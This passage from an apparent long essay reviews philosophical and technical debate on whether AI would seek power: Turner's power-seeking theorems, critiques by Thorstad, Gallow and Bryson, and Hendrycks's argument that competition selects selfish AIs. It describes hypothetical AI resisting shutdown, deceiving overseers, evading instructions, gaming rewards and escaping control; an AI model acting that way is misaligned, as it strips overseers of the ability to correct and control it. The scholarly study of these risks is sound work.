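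This is a good argument against expecting a machine to want power for its own sake. Bostrom would accept nearly all of it, since "whatever goals we set for it" is close to the orthogonality thesis. But the argument doesn't address the coffee robot, which never wanted power for its own sake. Natural selection is one way to produce a creature that avoids destruction, but a machine could also avoid it without an evolved instinct, just as most people file tax returns without one.

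Boudry's version of the reply does address Russell's coffee robot. He argues that the word "goal" covers two things. An evolved creature has drives that it cannot bargain away, that hold in every setting, and that belong to a self it tries to preserve. A programmed goal is narrow and tied to its context. In his view, Russell's robot is a machine with a goal of the evolved kind, because it pursues coffee above everything and treats anyone trying to switch it off as an obstacle. An ordinary delivery robot runs a routine, which stops when someone presses the switch, so the argument fails at its first premise. That may well be right about many machines, but the reassurance then depends on how people built them and would not carry over to a machine built differently.

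The evolutionary argument also gives cause for concern, because natural selection gave people their attachment to children and friends as well as their ambition. A machine that lacked one set of motives would also lack the other, so it could have no wish to rule people but also no wish to spare them. LeCun and Zador mention Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being, but someone would have to succeed in building that law into the machine.

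### Counting outcomes

Turner and colleagues wanted to replace the intuitions on both sides with a proof. They studied agents in Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds with a finite number of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward function that assigns a reward to each state. An optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible. They asked how many of the possible reward functions make a given action the best one.

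Suppose an agent can reach one outcome if it is shut down and three if it stays on, and that it will remain in whichever outcome it reaches. We don't know what it values, so we draw the value of each outcome independently from the same distribution, with no ties. Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best, and three of them require staying on, so staying on is best in three cases out of four. With 999 outcomes instead of three, it would be best in 99.9% of cases.

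The proof works by rearranging rewards. Any four different values, say 10, 7, 4 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 10 in only six of these, and in the other 18 the agent does better by staying on. Turner and colleagues prove a general version, with some conditions on the layout of the environment. If the futures open to the agent after one action include a relabelled copy of those open after another, at least as many rearrangements favour the first action as favour the second.

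They define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)].

Here V\*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for starting there. E is the average over possible reward functions. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the fraction in front turns the total into something like a rate per step. If values in the small example are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The state where the agent is still on has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

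Power here means the ability to achieve many different goals, not necessarily power over anyone. The result covers Pac-Man, where being caught by a ghost ends the game. Avoiding the ghost is best under most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score. The result is not true by definition. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one move leads to a state with more power than the alternative (3/4 against 2/3) but is the best move for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions.

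They also say they have not proved that superintelligent AI will seek power. One reason is that the theorems cover optimal policies, and trained systems are rarely optimal. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli removed that restriction in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). Their argument applies to many ways of making decisions, good or bad, as long as changing a setting can redirect the choice from one outcome to another. In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner predicts that trained systems will tend to seek power for most settings of the reward, insofar as they optimize their training reward.

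### Where the goals come from

Developers choose an AI's rewards and training examples for a purpose, not at random, and then test the result. Turner and colleagues concede this, but add that it may be hard to specify a reward that doesn't encourage power-seeking. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) replies that the claim of difficulty itself needs an argument, which the theorems don't provide.

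The result depends heavily on which goals training produces. Suppose training produces systems that rank shutdown highest in 96 cases out of 100, and leaves the other four with random goals. Staying on is then best in 3% of cases, instead of the 75% expected if all the goals were random. Training could also raise the figure. If a company rewards a robot only for deliveries, it must be on to earn any reward, and the figure may be close to 100%. The theorem does not show which example better describes real training.

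Some evidence suggests that when training misses its target, the result need not be random. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys but also acquired the goal of collecting keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad notes that such cases come from very simple systems, and that none involves a goal close to one that would require disempowering humanity.

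The same paper also objects to counting outcomes as a way to predict what an agent will do. It replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network. In the small example, if Dreamland has ten states, it contains ten of the 13 possible outcomes, so by this method the agent should go there 77% of the time. Adding Dreamland would then be an easy solution to the shutdown problem. It is more natural to think that any sensible agent would see the ten states as much the same. But then it matters which differences the agent cares about, and the number of states alone tells us little about shutdown either.

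The counting argument was supposed to work without assumptions about the agent's goals. It seems reasonable to reply that an agent with a job to do will care more about differences in the outside world than about differences between dreams, but that reply makes such an assumption.

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that goals are random and finds that most of Bostrom's list still doesn't follow. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we sample at random from all possible desires. If Sia has a single choice between two actions, her desires are as likely to favour one as the other, even if one is seizing resources. This is because Sia may care about how things happen as well as how they end. If all she wants is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to acquire advanced technology would only delay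 her.

Turner's figure of three in four does not contradict this, because it assumes the agent can choose among the three outcomes later. If staying on led to one of the three at random, and the distribution of values were symmetric, the odds would be even. Gallow agrees that Sia would lean towards actions that allow more choices later. Sia would also lean towards actions that leave less to chance and, in many decisions, towards keeping her present desires. The last of these matches an item on Bostrom's list, although *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

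An agent that leans towards having more choices may still risk its survival. Gallow has Sia choose between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette. If she survives the round, she faces the same choice again. With up to ten rounds, she has 11 possible plans: stop before any one of the ten rounds, or play them all. Ten of the 11 begin with pulling the trigger, so if we think she is equally likely to adopt any plan, we should expect her to play.

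### From useful to catastrophic

An agent may not seek power even when power would be useful to it. Gallow would find a billion dollars helpful but would not spend a lifetime trying to get it. Thorstad would not rob a bank, even with no chance of being caught. Bostrom's definition moves from what would help an agent to what the agent is likely to pursue, and Thorstad adds a further step, to the agent pursuing power so far that humanity permanently loses control. Only this last step supports an existential threat. A system that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, because its makers didn't intend that goal, but nobody would need to worry about it.

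But Thorstad's stated reasons for not robbing the bank are the welfare of other people, fairness and the rule of law, and a machine without human motives might lack such concerns. It would still treat some things as drawbacks, such as delay or the risk of failure, but harm to people would not have to be one of them.

Thorstad answers that language models have absorbed a good deal of moral understanding from human writing. When asked whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, GPT-4o refused and gave sensible reasons, though what a chatbot says about an imaginary case is weak evidence of what an agent would do. Thorstad is also reassured partly because machines resemble us, which gives up part of the premise that they lack human motives. LeCun and Zador base their reassurance on that premise. Both views could be right about different motives, but that would require an explanation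 of why training on human writing would pass on scruples but not ambition.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raised a related problem in 2021, arguing that the case for existential risk uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. An AI that could outwit humanity would need general intelligence, which presumably includes the ability to think about whether its own goals make sense. In the orthogonality thesis, the word refers only to skill at finding ways to achieve goals. Thorstad calls this the wise fool problem, because the imagined agent is wise enough to defeat humanity but too foolish to see anything wrong with doing so.

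This complaint is fair for some of the thought experiments. But an agent can understand an objection to its goals without being moved by it, just as a swindler can understand why fraud is wrong and still commit it. Bostrom also argues that a system's power matters more for predicting what it will do than whether it meets our standards of full rationality. Müller and Cannon show that we can't assume a general intelligence would keep a silly goal, but not that it would replace that goal with one that takes humans into account.

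Tarsney, who replies to both Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's argument, defends a limited form of convergence. In many situations we can't rank an agent's options by power unless we know something about its goals. Owning a laboratory gives more power than owning a newspaper to someone who wants to cure a disease, but less to someone who wants to win an election. This makes the theory a poor guide to most decisions. The difficulty shrinks as an agent gets close to absolute power, because an agent that can bring about any outcome is well placed whatever its goals. The theory is therefore most informative in this rare situation, which is also where it would matter most. Bostrom makes a compatible point about resources, arguing that an agent that faces equally powerful rivals, or has no easy way to expand, may find that acquiring more isn't worthwhile.

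### Whether there have to be lasting goals

So far both sides have mostly assumed that the machine has goals, but Gallow questions this assumption. Most of our technology does its work without wanting to, and a system might play chess, write emails and direct air traffic in the same way.

Omohundro argued that capable systems would end up with clear, stable goals whatever they started with. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It could travel in circles forever, paying for every ticket and ending up where it started. Others could exploit it by selling it the tickets. A system that can modify itself would find and remove such weaknesses until it behaved as if it were maximizing a single consistent measure of value.

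This argument works only if fixing the weaknesses is worth the effort. Bostrom notes that an agent that doesn't expect to meet a cunning bookmaker, or never bets, loses little by being somewhat inconsistent. Tarsney also doubts that the threat of exploitation would turn every highly optimized agent into a maximizer, although his own model assumes a maximizer. Omohundro's system needs a reason to improve itself in the first place, and a program that produces an answer and stops has no obvious one.

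Boudry thinks today's systems are like this. They do nothing unless someone asks them something, and a single product may consist of dozens of models that each run briefly, so no lasting entity exists to hold a goal. Tarsney agrees that language models aren't particularly agentic on their own. But developers can build one into a system that plans and carries out a user's task, and there is a lot of money in systems that can replace human labour this way.

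The coffee argument applies even to a goal that comes from a user and lasts for one task. Such a goal gives the system a reason to stay on until the coffee arrives, or until a months-long project ends, but no reason to care what happens after that. The larger fears require a goal that outlasts the task, and none of the theorems here shows that training will produce one.

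## Bryson's reply that culture is already the runaway intelligence, 2015 to 2025

None of the arguments about power-seeking explains where a machine's lasting goals would come from. Bryson answers that people put them in or leave them out. She defines intelligence as doing the right thing at the right time, and her 2015 chapter on pro-social behaviour adds that an action can be right only relative to a goal. For living things that goal usually relates to survival, but for AI "we the makers define the goals". A calculator does the right thing if it responds to its buttons, even though it doesn't respond to the weather.

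The intelligence and the motive can even belong to different parties. When someone searches the web, the search company's computers sort through billions of pages, but the search happens because the user wanted to know something. Bryson sees AI this way, as an extension of human agency. By 2015 it had made people and companies more capable without producing machines that competed with them for resources. By 2019 machines were better than people at chess, Go and lip-reading, but Bryson still found no ambition in them.

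This fits a search engine better than a language model, which learns to continue human text and then to follow instructions. In *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, Bryson (2026) describes such a model as a foundation derived from human culture, with "guardrails" that its makers design and train, and calls the result "by no means autonomous". But if the foundation comes from human culture, the makers did not choose everything in it. A 2017 paper in *Science*, which Bryson co-authored, found that programs trained on ordinary text pick up human-like biases. These biases are not motives, but they are an example of something the makers did not choose.

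### What no intelligence can do

In 2019 Bryson described artificial general intelligence as two myths. One is that a mind could become intelligent enough to solve every problem. The obstacle is combinatorics. An agent that can do 100 different things has 10,000 possible two-step plans, and each further step multiplies that number by 100, so there are 10²⁰ ten-step plans. A computer that checked a billion plans a second would need about 3,000 years to check them all. A computer a million times faster would need just over a day, but it would need about 3,000 years to check all the 13-step plans.

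Any intelligence can consider only a tiny fraction of its possible actions, so it needs some bias about where to look. Bryson argued that humans have developed so much more technology than other species because many people can search at once and share what they find. Machines can do this too, though running two searches instead of one takes twice the energy. She also thought that much of AI's recent progress came from mining what people had already discovered, and she expected this strategy to "soon plateau" once machines had caught up with human knowledge.

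If it did, progress continued by other means, since nobody had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem for a machine to mine. The combinatorial limit is real, but it also applies to people, and a machine can displace them without solving every problem. Computers beat every human chess player even though there are far too many possible games for any computer to examine them all.

### The missing gun

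The other myth is that a very powerful AI would be much like a person. Bryson thinks that human social motives often make no sense for an artefact. It is hard to say, for example, what it would mean for a spreadsheet to want acceptance from its peers. She compares motives to physical abilities. Just as a snake can't play the flute, however intelligent it is, a machine will not learn to dominate conversations, companies or countries unless someone designs it with humanlike goals and social abilities.

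Bryson uses this against a version of the chess robot that shoots the people who switch it off at night. She points out that no chess program has ever represented any resource off the board, except perhaps time, and none has been able to fire a gun. This amounts to denying the third premise of the argument about Russell's coffee robot, that the robot can foresee being switched off and do something about it. A chess program can't do either because its designers didn't give it the knowledge or the means.

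That is true of chess programs, but the AI agents that companies now sell are rather different. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) covers 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. To qualify, an agent had to be able to change things on a computer, choose its own tools and pursue broad objectives, such as "make money". Twenty of the 30 supported a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools, so users could add abilities that the developer never considered. Six business platforms offered agents that start work without any human involvement when an email arrives or a database changes. The researchers found no documented way to stop four of the 30 agents.

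A defender of Bryson can say that giving an agent general tools is also a design choice, and that whoever makes it is responsible. That is true, but it is a weaker claim than her original one that the chess robot story is ludicrous. The choice is also often split among several parties. One company may supply the model and another the agent, while the customer decides what the agent may do. Staufer and colleagues note that on business platforms, neither the provider nor the customer fully controls or sees what the other contributes. Only four of the 30 agents came with published safety evaluations of the agent itself.

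Unplanned behaviour doesn't require ambition either. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models from all the leading AI companies sometimes exploit loopholes in their tasks, and that using rewards to train them to reason makes this considerably more common.

### The explosion that already happened

Bryson takes seriously the worry that a system that learns how to learn can grow exponentially, and that people may then be unable to follow what it does. But she thinks it is a mistake to place this in the future, because it is "an excellent description of human culture over the last 10,000 years". She dates the start to the invention of writing, but writing is only a little over 5,000 years old, and 10,000 years is closer to the age of farming. The error makes little difference to her argument. In the 2015 chapter, Bryson suggests that we might think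 of language as the first AI. Nobody invented it, and it gives each speaker far more useful ideas than one person could come up with alone.

Nobody designed the whole system of people and their technology, and Bryson names global warming and the loss of species among its unplanned results. In one well-known story, a runaway AI turns the planet into paperclips. In Bryson's 2019 retelling, a filing robot does this so that it can keep every possible paper in order. In her 2026 slides, she applies the story to people and concludes that "We're the Paperclips", because we already turn fossil fuels and other living things into more biomass but fewer species.

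Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, give a similar account with more stages. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy stored it in institutions. A Sumerian scribe kept the grain accounts without understanding, or needing to understand, what they did for the economy. Evans et al. expect the next explosion to come from a mixed society of people and AI agents rather than a single giant mind. Agents can already copy themselves, divide a task among the copies and combine the results.

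Bryson treats companies and governments as artificial agents older than computers, an idea she takes from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. List (2021) argues in *Group agency and artificial intelligence* that corporations, courts and states can pursue goals of their own. A firm, for example, can keep pursuing a goal after every employee who chose it has left. List also argues that these groups raise some of the same moral and regulatory problems as AI.

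Bryson admits that corporations do try to dominate, and she attributes this both to the people in them and to "the undisciplined, evolutionary means by which they accrete size and power". The second reason is awkward for her because it doesn't depend on primate instincts. If an organisation can become power-seeking through the way it grows, without anyone designing it to be, the same might happen to a population of AI systems. Bryson herself concludes that such systems need regulating.

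People have mostly done well out of culture and many other large animals have done badly, so how reassuring a precedent it is depends on whose point of view one takes. But culture was made of people, and nothing in it could happen without them. Evans and colleagues expect most of the minds in the next intelligence explosion to be non-biological. They also say that humans will stay involved, filling roles in institutions alongside AI agents. But people would still have to build those institutions, and the earlier explosions don't guarantee that anyone will.

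### Whether machines would need a culture

If culture explains human success, a machine that was merely clever might not achieve much. The philosopher Neil Levy uses this argument against the singularity, the idea that machine intelligence will grow explosively and far surpass ours. *The Earthling's Secret Weapon* (Levy, 2016) begins with two British ships that became stuck in sea ice at King William Island, in the Arctic, in 1846. The crews were experienced and well equipped, and the local Inuit considered the island rich in resources, but every man died. About fifty years later, Roald Amundsen survived two winters on the same island because the Inuit taught him how.

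The skills he needed had taken generations to develop. An Inuit snow house, for example, kept the air inside above 10°C when it was below −25°C outside, without melting the walls. Levy thinks no one could work all this out alone. He calls the opposite view, that people owe their success to raw intelligence, the "Martian model", after the film *The Martian*, in which a stranded astronaut survives through science. He considers it intuitive but false.

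Children seem to have a built-in preference for copying over thinking. In one experiment that Levy describes, researchers used a rake to pull in sweets, with the tines facing down so that many slipped through. Chimpanzees turned the rake over and used the flat side, while children copied what they had seen. The chimpanzees did better on this task, but a child who copies faithfully can also learn techniques that nobody around can explain.

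Levy makes a similar argument about the combinatorial limit. Someone choosing a restaurant could consider the price, the food, the distance, the weather and even the phase of the moon, and a faster processor would only get further down an endless list. So machines will need rules of thumb too. Some human biases may also be useful in a group, because people who miss the flaws in their own theories are good at finding them in other people's.

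All this was more persuasive before language models. Levy considered a machine that had read everything people had written, but thought its advantage would fade as the world changed and its knowledge went out of date. However, agents can now look things up as they work. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) restates the argument that knowledge builds up across many people and generations, so a single system is outside that process. This may limit one machine, but would less clearly limit millions that read each other's work.

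Levy accepts that AIs could develop a culture of their own, and there is now some evidence on what that would take. *TerraLingua* (2026) studied populations of language-model agents in an artificial environment. Culture accumulated when the agents faced environmental pressure, had limited cognition and could leave artefacts for others to use. Without the right combination of conditions, the societies collapsed or stopped developing. Levy was therefore right that intelligence isn't enough, but the other conditions do not seem to be especially human.

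Levy's last reason for optimism is that groups reason better when their members disagree. AIs would therefore want people around as a source of different views, and want them to flourish, since miserable people would make poor colleagues. He concedes that AIs might simulate this diversity instead. People may also have less of it to offer. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) argues that relying on generative AI makes people's ideas more alike, which could also slow down human culture. In 2015, Bryson worried that people may grow more alike as AI makes them easier to predict and police. She recommended protecting privacy and eccentricity.

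### The microbe argument

Even if AI did compete with us by natural selection, Bryson sees no real reason to think it would wipe us out, because we have not wiped out the many species, particularly microbes, that we directly depend on.

It isn't surprising that those microbes are still here, because if people had destroyed the bacteria that keep soil fertile, nobody would have survived to notice. For most of history people did not know that microbes existed, so restraint had little to do with it. The same chapter lists species loss among the results of human culture. Together, the two facts suggest that a dominant system spares the species it depends on and is much less careful with the others.

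Under this comparison, humans are therefore safe only as long as machines depend on them. Machines now need people for chips, electricity, repairs and much else. In 1863 Butler predicted that machines would treat us kindly, much as we treat horses, because they would depend on us. Engines have since taken over most of the work that horses did, and rich countries keep far fewer horses. Horses are in no danger of extinction, but people decide how many there are and where they live. If humanity ended up in that position permanently, it would have survived but still suffered an existential catastrophe, because it would have lost power over its future.

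Bryson calls it extremely dangerous for a government to decide that a group of people is more trouble than its labour, security and innovation are worth. She says automation makes this worse because it could provide labour and innovation that somebody can own and control completely. The machines in this example have no wish to dominate anyone.

Kulveit and colleagues extend the same idea to the economy and culture, and argue that it doesn't take a single breakthrough, because many small replacements of human work and judgement could add up. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise argues that the risk often depends on how AI, people, institutions, infrastructure and incentives combine. Bryson would agree with much of this, since she also worries more about the whole system than about AI on its own. But her case against extinction rests mainly on machines lacking ambition and people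 being useful, and neither gives much protection against institutions that stop needing people.

### Engineering or evolution

Bryson's remedy is to hold people accountable for what their machines do. A company already answers for its accounts without explaining the synapses in its accountants' brains, and she thinks it can answer for its AI in the same way. An owner who misuses a system is at fault, but if the system does harm in normal use, the manufacturer is probably liable unless it can show it took proper care. Governments can also insist on safe or at least transparent designs, and professional bodies can write standards faster than legislatures can pass laws.

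The lack of human motives also makes machines harder to deter by law. The law deters people by threatening them with isolation and loss of standing, which people, as a social species, can hardly help caring about. Bryson doubts that anyone could build an equally deep concern into a machine, because engineers can take apart whatever they have designed. If she is right, punishing a machine would achieve nothing, so responsibility has to stay with people. She has called legal personality for AI "the ultimate shell company", while List tentatively allows that some AI systems might qualify as responsible agents, as companies do.

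Bryson also dislikes the term "co-evolution" because of her concern with responsibility. Pedreschi et al. (2025) use the term in *Human-AI Coevolution (Abstract Reprint)* to study the feedback loop between people and AI. In April 2025, in *Engineering and Responsibility*, she objected to biological metaphors for engineered systems because engineers have a kind of responsibility for their products that nobody has for true evolution. Even if AI changed which human genes spread, she would consider the process more like engineering, since people are conscious of what they are doing.

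This is a good reason not to let companies talk about their decisions as if no one controlled them, but it doesn't show that their products can't evolve. Dog breeders are responsible for the dogs they breed, and the dogs still change through selection. Lewontin's three conditions can hold whether or not anyone is to blame, and Bryson herself says that language evolved and that companies gain power by evolutionary means. It is more useful to ask how much control the responsible people have over which variants spread. An AI company chooses which of its models to keep and copy, but it has to consider what its rivals are selling.

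## Whether market competition breeds selfish AI, 2023 to 2025

A company that wants to sell only well-behaved AI still has to sell it against whatever its rivals offer. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that this pressure may end up shaping AI more than its makers' intentions do. The argument goes roughly like this:

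1. AI systems differ, new ones resemble earlier ones, and some spread faster than others, so natural selection acts on them.
2. Competition between companies, and between armies, makes this selection strong and wears down attempts to steer it.
3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, except under conditions that are unlikely to hold between AIs and people.
4. So the most influential AIs will probably be selfish.

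On this view, it doesn't help much if some developers build kinder systems, because others will build less kind ones that outcompete them.

### How selection would work

Few people dispute the first step. Customers, companies and armies want different things from AI, so Hendrycks expects many different systems rather than a single dominant one. New versions usually build on old ones, and even a system trained from scratch reuses designs and data that worked before. This doesn't require biological reproduction. For example, when Internet Explorer lost its users, Microsoft moved to Edge, a new browser that runs on the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome.

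Hendrycks illustrates the effect of competition by imagining companies that give their agents goals along with limits, such as "don't break the law". A less scrupulous company changes this to "don't get caught breaking the law". Its agent may rarely break the law, but it can do so whenever that looks profitable and safe, so it should usually do better. Competition may also weaken supervision. If nobody has had to correct an agent for a year, paying someone to check its work looks wasteful, and a company that keeps paying has higher costs than one that stops. The pressure could be stronger in a war, where leaders who are certain to lose without autonomous weapons may well accept what they see as a 10% chance of losing control of them.

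"Selfish" here describes anything that spreads at the expense of others, regardless of feelings. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, gets into an ant and makes it climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat them both. It does this without any ill will toward the ant. In the same sense, an AI that takes over a job and leaves someone out of work has behaved selfishly, even if it has no idea what a person is. This very wide sense of the word also covers the combine harvester, which spread at the expense of farm workers.

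The particular traits that Hendrycks thinks could help an AI spread are more worrying. Suppose a company has two equally good AIs, and one is easy to switch off while the company's daily operations depend on the other. The company is more likely to drop the first, even if neither AI wants to survive and nobody designed the second to be hard to remove. Deceiving people and gaining influence could help an AI in similar ways, although Hendrycks notes in an appendix that power-seeking or self-preservation can also reduce fitness.

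The historical evidence for the second step is that AI has become harder to understand as it has become more capable. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed rules people could read. AlphaZero taught itself to play, and language models later picked up abilities their makers had not foreseen. This is decent evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but weaker evidence that they would accept a system that works against them, because these programs mostly did what their buyers wanted.

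### Why AIs might not be kind to us

Natural selection also produced vampire bats that feed hungry neighbours and people who help strangers. Hendrycks reviews the usual explanations for such altruism and finds that most would make AIs kind to one another rather than to humans.

Reciprocity is one reason animals cooperate. They help those who may help them later, or help to gain a good reputation. But people rarely cooperate with ravens, which have little to offer them, and highly capable AIs might likewise find that people have little to offer them.

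Another is kinship. The biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule is that selection favours helping a relative when rb > c, where r is how closely the two are related, b is the benefit to the relative and c is the cost to the helper. For a person and a machine, r is effectively zero. We are much more closely related to cows, and that has not led us to treat them well.

Groups of cooperators can also beat groups of cheats, but this would favor including people only if a group of AIs gained something from it. Levy hoped people would contribute diverse views. Hendrycks grants that they may at first, but points out that adding toddlers to a jury doesn't make it more accurate.

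Intelligence alone could make AIs good to us by leading them to morality, but only if there are moral truths that reason can discover, those truths are good for humans, and the AIs act on them. Hendrycks thinks each of these is possible but wouldn't bet humanity's future on all three. For example, an AI that concluded it should maximize total pleasure might decide that machines could make better use of the space and energy people take up.

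This is a fairly convincing case that kindness to humans would not evolve by itself. It leaves open whether people could build it into AI, and Hendrycks suggests several ways to try.

### The proposed remedies

Developers can start with an AI's objectives, but these are easy to get wrong. In one boat-racing game, an AI learned to circle and hit the same three targets because that scored more points than finishing the race. It also crashed into other boats and caught fire. To avoid relying on one objective, Hendrycks suggests a "moral parliament", in which an AI simulates delegates for different moral theories and follows whatever they agree on. If people think there is a 40% chance that utilitarianism is right, utilitarians get 40% of the delegates.

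Rewarding good behaviour may only teach an AI to pass tests. Volkswagen did something similar when it installed software that cut its cars' emissions only during government tests. Hendrycks therefore also wants safeguards inside the AI, such as tools for inspecting what the network is doing and an artificial conscience that vetoes harmful actions.

Other remedies concern AIs as a group. Hendrycks proposes a "Leviathan", a coalition of cooperating AIs that, with human help, restrains any that turn dangerous. It would fail if one AI were stronger than all the rest combined, and would be disastrous if the coalition turned on people. Hendrycks also wants governments to regulate AI as strictly as aviation, hold off on AI rights for several decades, and cooperate internationally to end the competitive pressure. None of these measures is reliable alone, but Hendrycks hopes each will cover some of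 the others' gaps.

Nearly all of them are ways for people to influence which AIs spread and what they are like. So Hendrycks thinks people could control selection, but will probably fail to while they are competing with one another.

### The Price equation

Hendrycks writes that, since natural selection is bound to occur under these conditions, only its intensity is in question. But its direction is in question too. This is easiest to see from the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970. Hendrycks cites it to show that Darwinism doesn't depend on biology, but doesn't calculate anything with it. In its usual form, it is

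w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz).

If the trait is a tendency to evade instructions, z is 1 for a deployed copy of an AI that has the tendency and 0 for one that doesn't. The average, z̄, is the share of copies with the tendency, and Δz̄ is the change in that share over one round of copying. Each copy leaves w copies in the next round, and w̄ is the average of w.

Cov(w, z), the covariance of w and z, measures selection. It is positive if evading copies leave more copies than average and negative if they leave fewer. E(w Δz) measures how the trait changes in transmission. Δz is the difference in the trait between a copy and its successors, and E is the average over all copies. Multiplying by w gives more weight to changes in copies with many successors.

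In an invented example, 10% of copies evade instructions and multiply 1.2 times as fast as the rest, which leave one copy each. The average is then w̄ = 1.02, and the covariance is 0.1 × 1.2 − 0.1 × 1.02 = 0.018. Without any change in transmission, the evading share rises by 0.018/1.02, or about 1.8 percentage points, to 11.8%. The ratio of evading to obedient copies starts at 1 to 9 and grows by a fifth each round, so evading copies become the majority in the thirteenth round.

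Now suppose developers correct a fifth of the new evading copies in each round. The transmission term is 0.1 × 1.2 × (−0.2) = −0.024, which outweighs the 0.018. The share falls to about 9.4% in the first round and keeps falling, though it takes 48 rounds to get below 1%. If developers correct only a tenth, the share rises until it levels off at 40%. A rare tendency dies out only if developers correct more than one in six of the new copies that have it.

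The equation is a form of bookkeeping, so it doesn't show which of these numbers are realistic, but it does help locate the disagreement. Hendrycks expects the selection term to favour harmful traits and correction to be too weak to cancel it. A critic can reply that correction will be strong enough, or that the selection term will be negative because people won't buy or copy systems that misbehave.

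### Cowen asks for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen made the second reply in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*. Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%, and Cowen could not see how verbal arguments supported such an extreme conclusion. Biology and economics have many formal models, so Cowen asked Hendrycks to produce one that included two assumptions.

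The first is that, at least in the early days, people will reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, just as they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. Some may want a ruthless AI, but Cowen doesn't look for ruthlessness in research assistants and doubts that everyone else does. In the example above, if customers notice a fifth of the evading copies and drop them before they spread, the average evading copy leaves 0.96 successors. The selection term is then negative, and the trait declines even if nobody corrects anything.

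The other assumption is that people can steer AIs with contracts, as they steer employees whose work they can't fully observe. In economic theory, a well-designed contract can get the best possible result from a worker who doesn't mind risk. A worker who dislikes risk will shirk somewhat, but will usually still do a fair amount of work. If AIs shirked altogether, people might stop investing in them.

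It was reasonable to ask for a model, and the example above falls well short of one. It assumes that evading copies spread 1.2 times as fast, whereas a proper model would derive that figure from the choices of buyers, developers and AIs.

Cowen's assumptions don't settle much either. Hendrycks agrees that useful AIs will spread, but adds that AIs which only appear useful will spread too, for instance by telling people what they want to hear. We would need to know how often buyers can tell the difference. Contracts are also hard to apply to machines without human motives, since a contract has to offer something the other party wants. If the AI wants nothing beyond finishing its task, the contract may have to be with its owner.

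### Wolves and dogs

The fullest reply to Hendrycks is Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* (2024). The two philosophers accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but say this tells us little about the result, because the conditions are a bare minimum. They borrow the idea of "Darwinian spaces" from Godfrey-Smith, who treats populations as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions, including how accurately traits are copied, how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck, and whether small changes in design tend to bring small changes in success. Empires are a marginal case, because they grow at different rates but don't clearly reproduce. Most computer viruses are also marginal, because they copy themselves but don't mutate.

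Boudry and Friederich give three reasons to think AI development is some way from a typical case of natural selection. Companies take ideas from one another, so lines of descent become tangled. Engineers can redesign a whole system at once instead of waiting for small mutations. Most importantly, people with foresight decide what to try and what to keep.

The mixed ancestry of AI systems isn't reassuring in itself. In the small-family model, a norm that reduced births could still spread because people learned it from their peers. A harmful AI feature that sells well could spread from company to company in the same way.

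The point about foresight is much stronger. Boudry and Friederich compare AI with domesticated animals and define domestication by who controls reproduction. House cats are at best partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. People have more control over how dogs breed, and a dog that attacks people may never breed. Dogs vary, they inherit their temperament, and some leave more puppies than others, so they meet Lewontin's conditions. Yet many breeds have become meek and obedient, the opposite of selfish in the everyday sense.

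By this standard AI is still domesticated. People decided what to build and release, so GPT-5 did not come about through GPT-4 copying itself and competing in the wild. Boudry and Friederich conclude that Hendrycks uses two meanings of natural selection. His argument that selection will occur relies on a minimal meaning, which covers dog breeding, but his prediction that it will produce selfish AIs depends on a narrower one, in which nobody guides the process.

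This criticism of the general argument seems right, but Hendrycks has an answer for competitive markets. He says in the appendix that people mostly select whatever keeps them competitive, so their choices pass on the pressure instead of resisting it. Boudry and Friederich agree that in domestication "everything depends on the desires of the breeders". People bred the American Bully XL for aggression, and an army that selects AIs for their ability to kill would also have domesticated AIs. Domestication gives the breeders roughly what they want, which may be bad for everyone else.

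Boudry and Friederich concede that they would expect AIs to become selfish and dangerous, much as Hendrycks fears, if the AIs went feral, copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing time and money. Whether AIs could reach that point is a separate dispute, which intensified in 2026.

Boudry and Friederich add that even if AIs controlled their own development, they would plan it, so selection need not be blind. That would hardly reassure people, though, because they would no longer be doing the selecting.

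### Aircraft and reactors

Boudry and Friederich cite aviation to show that competition need not make a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete for passengers who value safety, and flying has become much safer. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer, although some early critics expected competition to erode its standards.

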